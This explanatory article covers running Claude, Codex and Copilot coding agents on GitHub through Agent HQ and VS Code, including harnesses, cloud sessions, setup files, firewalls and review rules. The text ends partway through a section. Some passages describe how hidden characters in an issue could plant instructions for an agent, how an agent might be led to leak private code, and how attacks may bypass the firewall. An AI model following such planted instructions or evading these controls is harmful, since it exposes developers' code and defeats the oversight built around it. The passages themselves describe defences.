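# Running Claude, Codex and Copilot agents side by side on one repository in GitHub Agent HQ

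## What is Agent HQ, and what did GitHub add in February 2026?

Agent HQ is GitHub's effort to let coding agents from several companies work on its platform. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects and teams' discussions about them. It also sells Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that includes an agent that can carry out a whole task unattended. In February 2026 GitHub added two competing agents to the Copilot subscription: Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A developer can give a task to one of the three agents or to all of them, and each sends back its own proposed change.

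### An ordinary bug fix

A project on GitHub lives in a repository, which holds its files and the full history of their changes. Suppose a customer of a web shop notices that an order weighing exactly ten kilograms ships for free when it should not. Someone on the team reports this in an issue, which is a task or bug report attached to the shop's repository. A developer takes the issue and creates a branch, a parallel line of the project's history where she can edit without affecting the version that customers use. She fixes the faulty comparison, adds a test and saves the result as a commit. Then she opens a pull request, which asks her colleagues to accept the changes on her branch. She could have opened it as a draft if she had wanted comments on unfinished work. A colleague reads the changed lines and asks for a second test. She adds it, and he merges the branch into the main version.

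People still write the issue and review the pull request, but a coding agent creates the branch, edits the files, runs the tests and opens the pull request as a draft. In GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025), chief operating officer Kyle Daigle presented it as a selling point that developers would keep using issues, pull requests and Git, the version-control system underneath GitHub.

### Model, harness and agent

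On GitHub, "Claude" can mean a language model or a complete coding agent, and users can easily pick one thinking they have picked the other.

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a test. The software that gives it those abilities is the harness. The developers of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, set out what happens after a user submits a request in VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*. Applied to the postage bug, the steps run like this:

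1. The harness combines the request with standing instructions, the state of the session and a list of tools that the model may call, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool, for example a search of the repository for the word "postage".
3. The harness checks that request against the permission rules, runs the search and captures the result.
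4. The result goes back to the model, which may call another tool, ask the developer a question or finish.
5. The harness files the messages, tool calls and code changes under the session and shows the developer the current status.

The middle steps can repeat many times before the bug is gone. An agent, in this vocabulary, is a model working inside a harness.

Anthropic and OpenAI each write a harness for their own models, and GitHub writes one that runs models from many companies. A developer who picks a Claude model from the Copilot menu gets Anthropic's model in GitHub's harness, while one who picks the Claude agent gets Anthropic's harness as well. When the Claude agent arrived in the editor, VS Code's *Your Home for Multi-Agent Development* (2026) said users would get the same prompts, tools and overall architecture as in other versions of Claude.

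| What the developer selects | Who makes the model | Who makes the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot with a Claude model | Anthropic | GitHub |
| Copilot with a GPT model | OpenAI | GitHub |
| The Claude agent | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| The Codex agent | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The agents also offer different models. In April 2026, GitHub began letting users of its website choose which model the two new agents run on, with four Claude models for the Claude agent and three GPT models for Codex (GitHub, 2026). Copilot offers many more models, so a new Claude model in Copilot may not be available in the Claude agent on GitHub.

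GitHub tested how much the harness matters by running four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, through five sets of programming tasks. Each model worked in both Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot, and its maker's own command-line agent. The success rates were about equal, with differences no larger than those between repeated runs of the same set-up. Copilot mostly used fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter their models, though on one benchmark it used 7% and 4% more with the two OpenAI models. GitHub was testing its own product. To make the main comparison fair, it also gave every harness the same context size and switched off tool search and connections to outside tools, which removed some of the differences between harnesses. Still, the result gives some reason to think that switching from a Claude model in Copilot to the Claude agent changes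 the available tools and commands, and perhaps the bill, more than the chance of getting a working fix.

### The announcement of October 2025

GitHub introduced Agent HQ on 28 October 2025 at Universe, its annual developer conference. Most of the announcement described features still to come. Daigle wrote that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (its agent Jules), Cognition (the company behind the coding agent Devin) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) would become available over the following months to anyone with a paid Copilot subscription. A common interface called mission control would let developers assign and follow the work of several agents from the website, the editor, a phone or the command line. Companies would get a "control plane", a set of administrative pages for deciding which agents and models employees may use.

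Much less was available that week. Codex was the only agent from another company that GitHub released, and it came in VS Code Insiders, the early-release build of the editor (GitHub, 2025). It required Copilot Pro+, one of the more expensive individual plans. The same build had a new Agent Sessions view, which listed local and cloud sessions together.

GitHub's own agents were further along. A week later, VS Code's *A Unified Experience for all Coding Agents* (2025) listed three releases from that year: an agent mode inside the editor, Copilot coding agent on GitHub's servers, and Copilot CLI. GitHub (2025) also announced during Universe that developers could hand a task from the command line to the cloud agent. But a subscriber could not yet assign the postage bug to Claude or Codex on GitHub and wait for a pull request.

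### The February 2026 additions

That changed on 4 February 2026, when GitHub opened a public preview of both agents to subscribers of Copilot Pro+ and Copilot Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. A public preview lets customers use a release while the company is still changing it. Subscribers could start the agents from the website, the mobile app or VS Code, and could assign an issue to Claude, Codex, Copilot or all three. They didn't need a separate account with Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Copilot subscription covered access. Each session used one premium request from the subscription's allowance. On 26 February GitHub extended the preview to Copilot Pro, for individuals, and Copilot Business, for companies. Individual subscribers turn the agents on in their own settings, while in a company an administrator has to enable them first.

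Version 1.109 of VS Code, called the January 2026 release, also let users run both agents in local sessions on their own machines. Local Codex sessions had been available for a few months, while local Claude sessions were new. Running Codex locally required OpenAI's VS Code extension and a Pro+ subscription, so the cheaper plans that gained Codex in the cloud on 26 February did not also gain it locally.

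The three companies' reasons for the arrangement are claims about their own products. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, argued in GitHub's *Pick your agent* that programmers lose time carrying context between separate tools, and that on GitHub the discussion stays attached to the code. He added that teams would need no new review process, because agents submit their work as draft pull requests like anyone else. He also recommended giving several agents the same problem so that competing solutions would expose trade-offs and edge cases early. Katelyn Lesse, head of platform at Anthropic, said that teams could "iterate and ship faster and with more confidence". Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI also spoke of speed and confidence, reusing several sentences from October, and said the integration would put Codex in front of millions more developers.

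None of them supported their claims with measurements. Embiricos's last point is the easiest to believe, because it concerns distribution and GitHub already had the audience. TechRadar's *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* attributes the move to a commercial motive, GitHub's hope of attracting and keeping users who want more flexibility.

### Where it stood by December 2026

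Claude and Codex were probably still in preview. GitHub labelled them that way in a June 2026 version of its documentation and announced no change in its Copilot release notes of 16 November. By June, access had widened slightly to include a new individual plan, Copilot Max. GitHub had also renamed its own agent from Copilot coding agent to Copilot cloud agent.

Two of the five companies named in October 2025 had delivered agents. The June documentation lists models for only two third-party agents, Claude and Codex. In November, GitHub (2026) offered Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon model in Copilot alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but the Gemini model runs in GitHub's harness, not as Google's own agent, Jules.

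On 2 June 2026, GitHub (2026) launched agent apps, which partners build and customers install from GitHub's marketplace. Customers can then assign an app to an issue or mention it in a pull request, much as they would Claude. GitHub's *Agent apps* explains that each app runs on Copilot cloud agent, so an app is closer to a specialised Copilot than to a fourth agent alongside Claude, Codex and Copilot. The partner may supply a prompt, a choice of model, and tools that connect to its own systems. GitHub bills the AI usage to the customer's Copilot subscription.

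The first agent apps came from companies that sell tools for other parts of software work. In an August walkthrough, GitHub imagined a developer changing a sign-up page. An agent from Amplitude, an analytics company, checks whether that step keeps customers. One from LaunchDarkly adds a switch for releasing the change to a few users at a time. Before the merge, an agent from PagerDuty, which handles outage alerts, reviews 90 days of incidents and advises whether to proceed. The walkthrough names nine partners, not including Google, Cognition or xAI. GitHub said at the launch that it would later let anyone build an agent app. In September, GitHub's *Using agent apps* still labeled the feature a preview, available on all paid Copilot plans.

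GitHub seems to have only partly delivered the Copilot CLI support that Rodriguez described in February as "coming soon". By October, developers could start a cloud session elsewhere and continue it in Copilot CLI, as GitHub (2026) announced at that year's Universe. But those sessions run on the Copilot harness. The Claude and Codex harnesses were available in VS Code, and GitHub did not mention a way to run them from Copilot CLI in its announcement.

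In VS Code, the name "Agents window" replaced "Agent HQ". The 2025 Agent Sessions view was a list within the editor. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) added a separate Agents window to the standard version of VS Code, as a preview, for people who want to delegate tasks more than edit code. It collected Copilot and Claude sessions from every project on the machine. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands on with the new Agents window in VS Code 1.120* (2026) found the window most useful on a second monitor, with the editor still open on the first. By October, VS Code (2026) was describing the Agents window as having grown out of the editor's Agent HQ work. The old name survives in a few places, such as the handle of the agent app from the security company Endor Labs, which ends in "github-agenthq".

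Choosing an agent in VS Code had also become more confusing. According to VS Code's *Choose an agent harness*, new sessions use the Copilot harness by default. Claude is on the menu unless a company's settings remove it, but Codex stays hidden until the developer installs OpenAI's extension or turns on an experimental setting. Two of the labels are easy to misread. "Local" is the name of an older harness that Microsoft will remove in February 2027, although the other harnesses can also run on the developer's machine. "Cloud" always means the Copilot harness on remote servers. In mid-2026, VS Code's instructions were still to select Cloud and then choose Claude or Codex from a second menu of partner agents. A developer who still selects Cloud in December and then picks a Claude model is working with Copilot.

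GitHub's newest product, Copilot Fusion, selects the model or mix of models for each step of a task, so users don't have to choose. In *GitHub Universe*, Constantin (2026) reported on it from the October conference. On the same day, GitHub began offering its Enterprise customers every Copilot feature without a separate Copilot subscription, and they pay for the AI credits they use.

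## How does a developer start an agent from GitHub, a phone or VS Code?

A developer can give a task to Copilot, Claude or Codex on GitHub's website or in its mobile app, and the agent runs on GitHub's servers. VS Code can also run the agents on the developer's own computer, but its current guides cover only Copilot for cloud runs.

| Where she starts | Where the agent works | Agents available |
|---|---|---|
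| Agents tab or header menu on github.com | GitHub's servers | Copilot, Claude, Codex |
| Assignees menu of an issue or pull request | GitHub's servers | Copilot, Claude, Codex |
| GitHub Mobile | GitHub's servers | Copilot, Claude, Codex |
| VS Code, with an agent selected | Her machine, or another one she connects to | Copilot and Claude; Codex after extra set-up |
| VS Code, with Cloud selected | GitHub's servers | Copilot |

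GitHub's list of places to start Claude and Codex dates from June 2026, and VS Code's guides from late November.

### The website and the phone

Before her first session, an individual subscriber opens her Copilot settings, chooses which repositories the agents may work in, and switches on Claude, Codex or both. If someone else owns the repository, that person or organisation has to enable the agent too. To give the postage bug to Claude, she then follows the steps that GitHub set out in February:

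1. She opens the Agents tab in the shop's repository, or the agents menu in the site's header.
2. She types what she wants, for example that an order of exactly ten kilograms should no longer ship free.
3. She opens the agent menu at the prompt box and selects Claude.
4. She submits the request. The session appears in a list, where she can watch it live or read it later.

If the team has already reported the bug in an issue, the developer can assign the issue to agents from its Assignees menu instead of writing a prompt. Selecting all three agents there is the easiest way to get competing solutions, because each receives the same written task. In the Agents tab she picks one agent per request, so she would have to submit the same text three times.

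Pull requests also have an Assignees menu, where a developer can assign any of the agents to an open pull request, including one that a colleague started. For a smaller change, she can mention @copilot, @claude or @codex in a comment.

In GitHub Mobile, the developer opens the Agents view from the home screen or a repository, or taps the plus button. She then types the request and picks an agent as she would on the website. The phone only sends the task and displays progress, so she can put it away once the session starts.

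### VS Code in February 2026

The editor gave developers more to decide. Version 1.109 had three types of session, which VS Code distinguished by where the agent ran and how closely the developer worked with it:

- **Local** sessions ran on her machine and were interactive. The agent edited the files in the project she had open.
- **Background** sessions also ran on her machine, but unattended. The agent edited a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, so its changes did not mix with hers.
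- **Cloud** sessions ran unattended on GitHub's servers. Only these were visible to her team, through issues and pull requests.

Claude and Codex could run in local or cloud sessions, but only Copilot could run in background sessions. This made it awkward to run the agents side by side on one machine, because two local sessions in the same project could change the same file at the same time, which background sessions prevented. Cloud sessions were safer for competing attempts.

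To start an agent in VS Code, the developer clicked the chat icon in the title bar, opened the Agent Sessions view, and chose a session type and an agent. What she had to install depended on both choices. Local Codex needed an extra extension, but local Claude didn't, because VS Code ran Anthropic's harness through the Claude Agent SDK. GitHub (2026) labelled local Claude a public preview and supplied its models through the Copilot subscription. Claude and Codex in the cloud needed no extension from Anthropic or OpenAI. To start Copilot's own cloud agent from the editor, she needed the GitHub Pull Requests extension, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot cloud agent in your IDE*.

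In a Claude session, she also chose whether the agent could edit automatically, had to request approval before each change, or had to present a plan before starting. A VS Code tutorial from June suggested starting cautiously by asking Claude to inspect the current branch and propose one small refactor without editing any files.

### The Agent Host

VS Code has since changed how it runs agents. The harness used to run inside each editor window's extension process, so closing the window stopped the agent. A second window had to load its own copy of everything, and neither window could show the other's session.

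The replacement is the Agent Host, a separate process that runs the harnesses and keeps their sessions. The VS Code developers built it so that sessions would survive the closing of a project folder and so that Copilot in the editor would use the same harness as GitHub's other Copilot products (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026, *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions*).

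Suppose the developer asks Claude, in VS Code, to fix the postage bug:

1. The editor window sends her prompt to the Agent Host.
2. The host passes it to an adapter for Claude, which runs Anthropic's SDK. Anthropic's harness then works through its usual cycle of calling the model and running tools.
3. The adapter translates what happens, such as a message, a tool call or a request for permission, into a common format called the Agent Host Protocol.
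4. The host updates its record of the session and sends the update to every connected window.

If a window loses its connection, the host later sends it either the updates it missed or a fresh copy of the session. Copilot and Codex have their own adapters.

The common format covers what the developer sees and controls. Each harness still manages context and calls tools in its own way, and Claude keeps its own slash commands, shortcuts such as /review that a user types into the chat. The Claude agent in VS Code should therefore behave much like Anthropic's own product, though Lourens and colleagues describe the design but report no tests of this.

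When the Agent Host runs on the developer's own machine, she can close the project but has to leave VS Code running. According to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, the agent also loses any tools that come from a particular window, such as those of an installed extension, when that window closes.

### Starting an agent in VS Code now

The menus have changed along with the design. To start a session today, the developer goes through these steps:

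1. She selects New Chat in the editor's Chat view, or New in the Agents window, where she also picks a folder or repository.
2. She opens the Session Target menu and selects Copilot, Claude, Codex or Cloud. The menu lists only the choices whose requirements she meets.
3. In the Agents window, she decides whether the agent should edit the project folder directly or work in a new worktree.
4. She picks a model, types the task and sends it.

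Claude and Codex can now also use worktrees, which removes the obstacle that existed in February to running several agents on one machine. The developer can start three sessions on the postage bug, each with its own worktree, so no agent will overwrite another's edits. Compare Models, a preview feature, can start the competing attempts for her.

A developer should choose the agent carefully, because she cannot change it after the first prompt. Sessions on the Copilot harness, the Claude harness or the experimental Codex integration cannot pass their work to another harness. Only the old Local harness, which Microsoft is about to remove, allows that. An experimental setting lets her group chats with different agents in one session, so that Copilot can write a change and Claude can review it. The second chat can read the saved files but starts without the first chat's conversation, so she has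 to repeat any requirements that matter.

Claude needs little setup. The developer can pay for its models through her Copilot subscription or with her own Anthropic API key. If she has set up both, the model menu groups the models by provider, and the provider of the model she selects bills her for the next message.

Codex takes more work to add, and VS Code offers two ways to do it. OpenAI's extension puts Codex in the Chat view only. The experimental integration runs Codex through the Agent Host and puts it in the Agents window, and a second setting adds it to the Chat view. With the integration, a developer can sign in with either a Copilot Pro+ subscription or a ChatGPT account, including a free one. Developers on cheaper Copilot plans can therefore run Codex locally, which they could not do through Copilot in February.

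The November guides no longer describe the partner-agent menu, so it is unclear whether VS Code can still start Claude or Codex in the cloud. A developer who cannot find the menu can start the session from GitHub's website or a phone instead.

### Choosing a model

On the website, the developer picks a model for Claude or Codex when she starts the task, a choice that GitHub added in April 2026. By late June the lists had changed and gained an Auto option:

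| Agent | Models in April 2026 | Models on 24 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Auto, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | Auto, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano |

With Auto, Copilot's automatic selection picks the model. The developer still picks the agent herself.

Even the June lists are almost certainly out of date. GitHub (2026) scheduled four of the five Claude models to leave Copilot on 1 September, though individuals on annual plans keep one of them, Sonnet 4.6. GitHub (2026) then set 2 October as the last date for the fifth, Opus 4.7. Both notices apply to all of Copilot and don't mention the Claude agent, but an earlier case suggests that the agents lose retired models too. *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (GitHub, 2026) gave 1 June as the retirement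 date for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the model was missing from the Codex agent's list later that month. If GitHub treated the Claude agent the same way, most subscribers can no longer choose any of the Claude models in the table. GitHub recommended Sonnet 5 and newer versions of Opus as replacements in Copilot.

Copilot itself has much newer models. GitHub (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (GitHub, 2026) announced two more on 17 November. Both announcements list the places where subscribers can select the new models, including Copilot's cloud agent, but neither mentions the Claude or Codex agent. GitHub said in April that the two agents would get new models "as they become available", so they may well have these by now. But a developer who wants the Claude agent for Opus 5.5 should check the menu first. If the model isn't there,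 she can use it in Copilot if she has one of the more expensive individual plans or a company plan.

### Continuing on another device

At its Universe conference in October 2026, GitHub presented agent sessions that a developer can continue on any of her devices. She can start a cloud session from her phone, steer it from VS Code and check it on the GitHub website. She can also open it in Copilot CLI or in the GitHub Copilot app, a separate program for working with agents. The agent runs on GitHub's servers, so it keeps working when she closes her laptop.

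In VS Code, this works only for Copilot, because VS Code uses the Copilot harness for every cloud session, even one with a Claude model.

Since February, a developer has been able to start a Claude or Codex session on GitHub from her phone and follow it on the website, or the other way round. She can comment on the resulting pull request from either. GitHub does not appear to have announced support for continuing these sessions in Copilot CLI or the Copilot app.

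VS Code supports Claude better than Codex for agents running on a developer's own machine. According to VS Code's *Understand sessions and chats*, she can switch between the Chat view and the Agents window in the middle of a Copilot or Claude session, but in a Codex session only with the experimental integration. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that VS Code could also continue recent Copilot and Claude sessions from other applications. VS Code's guide now lists Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) and Codex among those applications. A developer who began the postage fix in Claude Code can finish it in VS Code. If she began it in Codex, she may first have to quit Codex, because only one application can write to the conversation at a time.

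A developer can also connect to an Agent Host on another computer from VS Code or a browser. The agent then works on that computer, which has to stay on. The VS Code documentation describes these connections for agents in general, but warns that the choice of harness depends on the environment.

Controlling a development machine from a phone is newer. In May, GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) announced that developers could follow a Copilot CLI session from the mobile app, send it further instructions and approve its requests. In October, GitHub extended phone control to machines running the Agent Host. The developer runs a command that registers the machine with her GitHub account, and can then start and direct work on it from GitHub Mobile. This is still a preview, and according to VS Code, the supported sessions differ between apps. Copilot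 is the only agent GitHub has clearly said works this way.

None of the agents can move a half-finished local session to the cloud. The developer has to start a separate cloud session, which begins without her local conversation or any files she has not uploaded. If she expects to shut her laptop before the agent finishes, she should start the task in the cloud.

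## What happens between assigning a task and merging the result?

In a cloud session, an agent works on a temporary machine, puts its changes in a draft pull request and asks the developer for a review. The developer can send the work back with comments until it is satisfactory, and then a person merges it. Most of GitHub's detailed guides describe only its own agent, Copilot. For Claude and Codex, GitHub mainly says in general terms that the same security protections, mitigations and limitations apply, so some details that are certain for Copilot are only likely for the other two.

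### From the issue to the draft pull request

When the developer assigns the postage issue to Copilot, an eyes emoji soon appears on the issue, followed by a linked draft pull request. The pull request's timeline shows that Copilot has started work, and a View session button opens the live log. If none of this happens, GitHub's *Copilot is not available in the "Assignees" list on my issue* suggests waiting a while and refreshing the page.

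*Codex as a GitHub Copilot Coding Agent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex immediately opens an empty draft pull request to establish the branch, then adds commits as it works. The draft's contents in the first few minutes are therefore a poor basis for judging the fix.

The agent receives the issue's title and description, the comments already on it and any extra instructions from the developer, according to Vaughan, who blogs about Codex. According to GitHub's *Application card*, which describes how its agents work and their limitations, GitHub combines this text with other relevant information to form the prompt and filters out hidden characters. An attacker could use such characters to plant instructions that people reading the issue would not see. The developer can attach a screenshot of the wrong postage, but GitHub removes any image larger than 3 MiB.

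Next, the agent looks for the relevant code. Copilot has a search tool that matches meaning as well as exact words, so a search for "free shipping" could find a function that mentions only postage. The agent then corrects the comparison, writes a test, and runs the project's tests and linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes. It saves the changes as commits and pushes them to GitHub.

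Copilot can push only to a single branch. For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/", so the agent cannot change the main version of the shop's code directly. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can change only one repository per run and opens exactly one pull request per task. If the shop kept its website and warehouse software in separate repositories, and both had the postage bug, the developer would have to assign two tasks.

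GitHub scans the new code for security problems before the agent finishes. The agent then updates the pull request's description to explain the changes and requests the developer's review. The description may also mention anything the agent could not access.

A developer who starts a Copilot session from the Agents tab can have it research the repository, propose a plan and edit a branch, and wait to create a pull request until she likes the result. GitHub describes this workflow only for Copilot, and only when it is used on GitHub's website. Tasks sent to Copilot from other programs, such as Slack or Jira, lead directly to a pull request.

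### How GitHub prepares the machine

GitHub runs agents on GitHub Actions, the service teams normally use for automated jobs such as testing every change. It starts a temporary machine for each session, running Ubuntu Linux by default, and destroys it when the session ends, along with any work the agent has not pushed.

A fresh machine lacks most of the outside packages the shop's code needs. The agent can try to work out what to install, but this can be slow and unreliable, and may fail completely if some packages are private. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* recommends a file called copilot-setup-steps.yml, which lists commands to run before the agent starts. For a web shop written in TypeScript, its commands could copy the repository to the machine, install Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and download the packages.

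The file has no effect until the team merges it into the repository's default branch. If one step fails, GitHub skips the remaining steps and starts the agent anyway. A failed download can therefore leave the agent unable to run the tests, and the developer may blame the model for a poor fix. The session log shows how the setup went, so she should check it before trying another agent.

A team can also use the setup file to choose a more powerful machine, a Windows machine or one of its own. It cannot choose a Mac, so the agent cannot build and test an iPhone app during the session. The agent does not receive the passwords and keys that the repository's ordinary Actions jobs use. If it needs a key for a test database, for example, the team has to add one to a separate group of settings called the "copilot" environment.

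In mid-2026, a session could last at most 59 minutes. The setup file can shorten this limit but not extend it, and GitHub advises breaking longer tasks into smaller ones. The postage fix should fit easily, but a rewrite of the whole checkout might run out of time even if the model were capable of it.

A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. By default, it allows the addresses that Copilot needs to work with GitHub, along with a recommended list of common sources for software packages, operating-system updates and browsers. The purpose is to prevent leaks. An agent might send private code somewhere by mistake, or follow a malicious instruction to do so. (Vaughan writes that the agents can access the internet by default, which GitHub contradicts.)

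Suppose one of the shop's tests requests current prices from a courier's website. The firewall blocks the request, and a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. If the request is legitimate, an administrator can add the address to the allowlist.

The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts with its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not cover setup steps or MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. The firewall does not work on Windows machines or on a team's own machines, so teams that use those have to supply their own network controls.

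### Which settings apply to Claude and Codex

GitHub's general statement about protections and limitations seems to cover the time limit, the firewall and the restriction to one repository. It is less clear whether the statement covers the setup file, because the file's name and instructions refer to Copilot.

There is more specific evidence that Codex runs on the machine the team selected in the setup file. GitHub says that teams using Codex on their own machines or on a private network must allow extra addresses belonging to npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages. This requirement makes sense only if Codex runs on the selected machine. GitHub does not explain it, but probably downloads the Codex software from npm at the start of a session.

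GitHub lists no extra addresses for Claude. But when GitHub extended the preview in February, it described all three agents as running on one shared platform, so Claude very likely uses the same file. Developers can check by looking for their setup steps in the log of a Claude session.

I would be less sure about the firewall.

GitHub defines the firewall's coverage by the Bash tool, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses each run commands in their own way, and GitHub does not explain how the firewall recognises those commands. A cautious team could ask each agent to fetch a harmless page that is not on the permitted list and see whether the warning appears.

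### Reviewing the draft

The tests that the agent ran on its own machine do not replace the repository's automated checks. Many teams have workflows, which are jobs that GitHub Actions runs on every pull request. On a pull request from Copilot, these jobs wait until someone with write access to the repository clicks "Approve and run workflows", so a draft may show no failed checks only because nobody has started them.

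GitHub makes the checks wait because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, and the agent may have changed the code they run. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to look especially carefully at changes to the workflow files. For the postage fix, the developer should see a changed comparison and a new test, and can start the checks within a minute.

Larger changes may need several rounds, which makes waiting for approval a nuisance. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents this as trading some security for faster feedback. The trade looks more reasonable if the repository's workflows can't access valuable secrets.

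### Asking for changes by comment

The developer requests a change by mentioning @copilot, @claude or @codex in a comment on the pull request. Suppose Claude has fixed the postage bug and tested an order of exactly ten kilograms. She comments, "@claude Please also test an order of 9.99 kg, which should still ship free." A session starts, and a few minutes later Claude pushes another commit, replies "Added the 9.99 kg case; all tests pass" and requests her review. Her colleague has also commented, "Should we show the weight limit at checkout?" He didn't mention an agent, so the question is left for the team to answer.

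Since August 2025, Copilot has acted on comments only when someone with write access explicitly mentions it, a change that GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) attributes to user feedback. On a public repository, a stranger can still suggest an improvement, but the developer must mention Copilot to have it act on the suggestion.

Each time she does this, Copilot starts a new session. GitHub says the new session carries over context from the previous one on that pull request, so she doesn't have to explain the whole bug again. It runs on a new machine, though, because GitHub destroyed the first one.

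The agent receives her comment along with other context, but GitHub does not list which parts of the discussion are included. One of its sample requests is "@copilot Address this comment", which could work only if the agent also received the comment being addressed. A requirement from a long discussion elsewhere is worth repeating in the request. GitHub also recommends submitting several review comments together, presumably so the agent can deal with them in one session.

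GitHub confirms that when a developer mentions Claude or Codex, the agent makes changes and requests review again. It does not say whether their follow-up sessions keep earlier context, as Copilot's do. They probably do, since GitHub advertises shared context for all three agents, but restating an important requirement takes only a sentence.

Copilot normally pushes the new commits to the existing pull request's branch. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) explains that before March 2026, Copilot opened a second pull request on top of the first. Developers can still ask for a separate pull request in their comment, which is useful if the original belongs to a colleague who may not want an agent's commits mixed with theirs.

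A developer can click "Fix with Copilot" to have Copilot resolve a merge conflict, which arises when two people have changed the same lines in different ways. When she requests follow-up work in an ordinary comment on the website, she can pick another model; otherwise Copilot uses the one that created the pull request. She cannot pick a model in a comment on a particular line of code.

Copilot does not respond to mentions on merged or closed pull requests. In March, it also could not work on pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository through which outsiders usually contribute to open-source projects. If Copilot gets stuck while handling a comment, GitHub suggests posting the comment again. If it gets stuck on the original issue, the developer can unassign Copilot and then reassign it.

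### How far an agent resembles a colleague

GitHub says teams can review an agent's work like anyone else's. That is fair for reading and commenting, but GitHub's permission rules treat Copilot quite differently from a teammate.

Many repositories require at least one person to approve a pull request before it is merged. A developer who asks a colleague to fix a postage bug can give that approval herself, but if she asks Copilot to fix it, her approval doesn't count and her colleague has to approve the change instead. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the commits and her as co-author, which fits the idea that the work is partly hers.

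The rule prevents a developer from having an agent write a change and then approving it herself to get around a requirement that two people look at all new code. But a project with one maintainer and a required approval would have nobody left to approve Copilot's work. If the repository requires no approvals, the developer can review and merge the fix alone.

According to Vaughan, Codex cannot mark its draft pull request as ready for review or merge it, and neither can the other coding agents on GitHub. Vaughan relies on GitHub's original announcement of the Copilot agent, so this evidence is older than it looks. When that agent launched, TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* reported that it needed human approval at each stage of its workflow.

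GitHub has since relaxed some of this. Administrators can now let the automated checks start without a click. A team can also set up an automation that starts Copilot on a schedule, or whenever someone opens an issue, so nobody has to assign the task. GitHub mentions an "agent merge" option that users have to enable in its desktop Copilot app, but doesn't mention one for Claude or Codex sessions on its website.

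A colleague can also do things that no setting lets the agent do. He can notice a discussion without being mentioned, fix the same bug in a second repository, or return to a pull request after the merge because a customer has complained. With an agent, the developer has to start each of these jobs herself or set up an automation for Copilot in advance.

### The other @claude and @codex

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer their own GitHub integrations, which use the same names as the agents in Copilot. A developer who types @claude may reach either the agent in her Copilot subscription or a separate installation that Anthropic bills for.

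| | Claude or Codex through Copilot | Anthropic's integration | OpenAI's integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A switch in the Copilot settings | A GitHub App, a secret key and a workflow file | Codex cloud and a switch in the Codex settings |
| Where the agent runs | GitHub Actions | GitHub Actions | OpenAI's cloud |
| How to call it | Assign an issue or pull request, or mention it in a pull request | Mention it in an issue or pull request | Mention it in a pull request |
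| Account for model use | GitHub Copilot | Anthropic, or a cloud provider | OpenAI |

Anthropic's version, Claude Code GitHub Actions, takes more work to install but gives the team more control. A repository administrator installs Anthropic's GitHub App, stores an API key or a token from a Claude subscription, and adds a workflow file. The team can edit that file to run Claude on a schedule or after any GitHub event. When someone mentions @claude, the agent replies in a comment, which it updates as it works. Anthropic requires the caller to have write access by default, and rejects calls from bots to prevent them from triggering Claude in a loop.

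OpenAI's integration mainly reviews existing code. Commenting "@codex review" on a pull request starts a review that flags only problems in the two most serious categories. A team can also have Codex review every new pull request automatically, as OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains. Mentioning @codex with any other request starts a task in OpenAI's cloud, with the pull request as context, and the agent can push a fix if it has permission.

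None of the three companies appears to document what happens when a repository has both GitHub's version of an agent and the vendor's own. Going by their separate descriptions, a comment such as "@claude add a test" on a pull request meets the conditions for triggering both versions of Claude. Two agents could then push competing commits to the same branch, and the developer would pay for model use through both Copilot and Anthropic. The same could happen with Codex. The Codex agent in Copilot might also treat "@codex review", a special command in OpenAI's integration, as an ordinary task.

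When a developer enables Claude or Codex through Copilot, GitHub installs an app for the agent. This app doesn't appear in the list of installed GitHub Apps, but its actions appear in the audit log. If the list includes a Claude app, it is Anthropic's own.

The simplest precaution is to keep only one version of each agent. A team that wants both versions of Claude can change the phrase that triggers Anthropic's version, which is @claude by default. It must also change the workflow's starting condition, because Anthropic's sample file starts the job only for comments that contain @claude. OpenAI describes no equivalent setting for @codex, so a team that wants OpenAI's automatic reviews could leave Codex switched off in Copilot.

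## What do the agents know about the repository, and what record do they leave?

Copilot, Claude and Codex can all read a repository's code, commit history, issues and pull requests, but they look for different instruction files, and GitHub documents its memory feature only for Copilot. An agent on GitHub does not receive the conversation a developer had with another agent, so it has to work from what that agent left behind, mostly commits and comments.

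### What an agent can draw on

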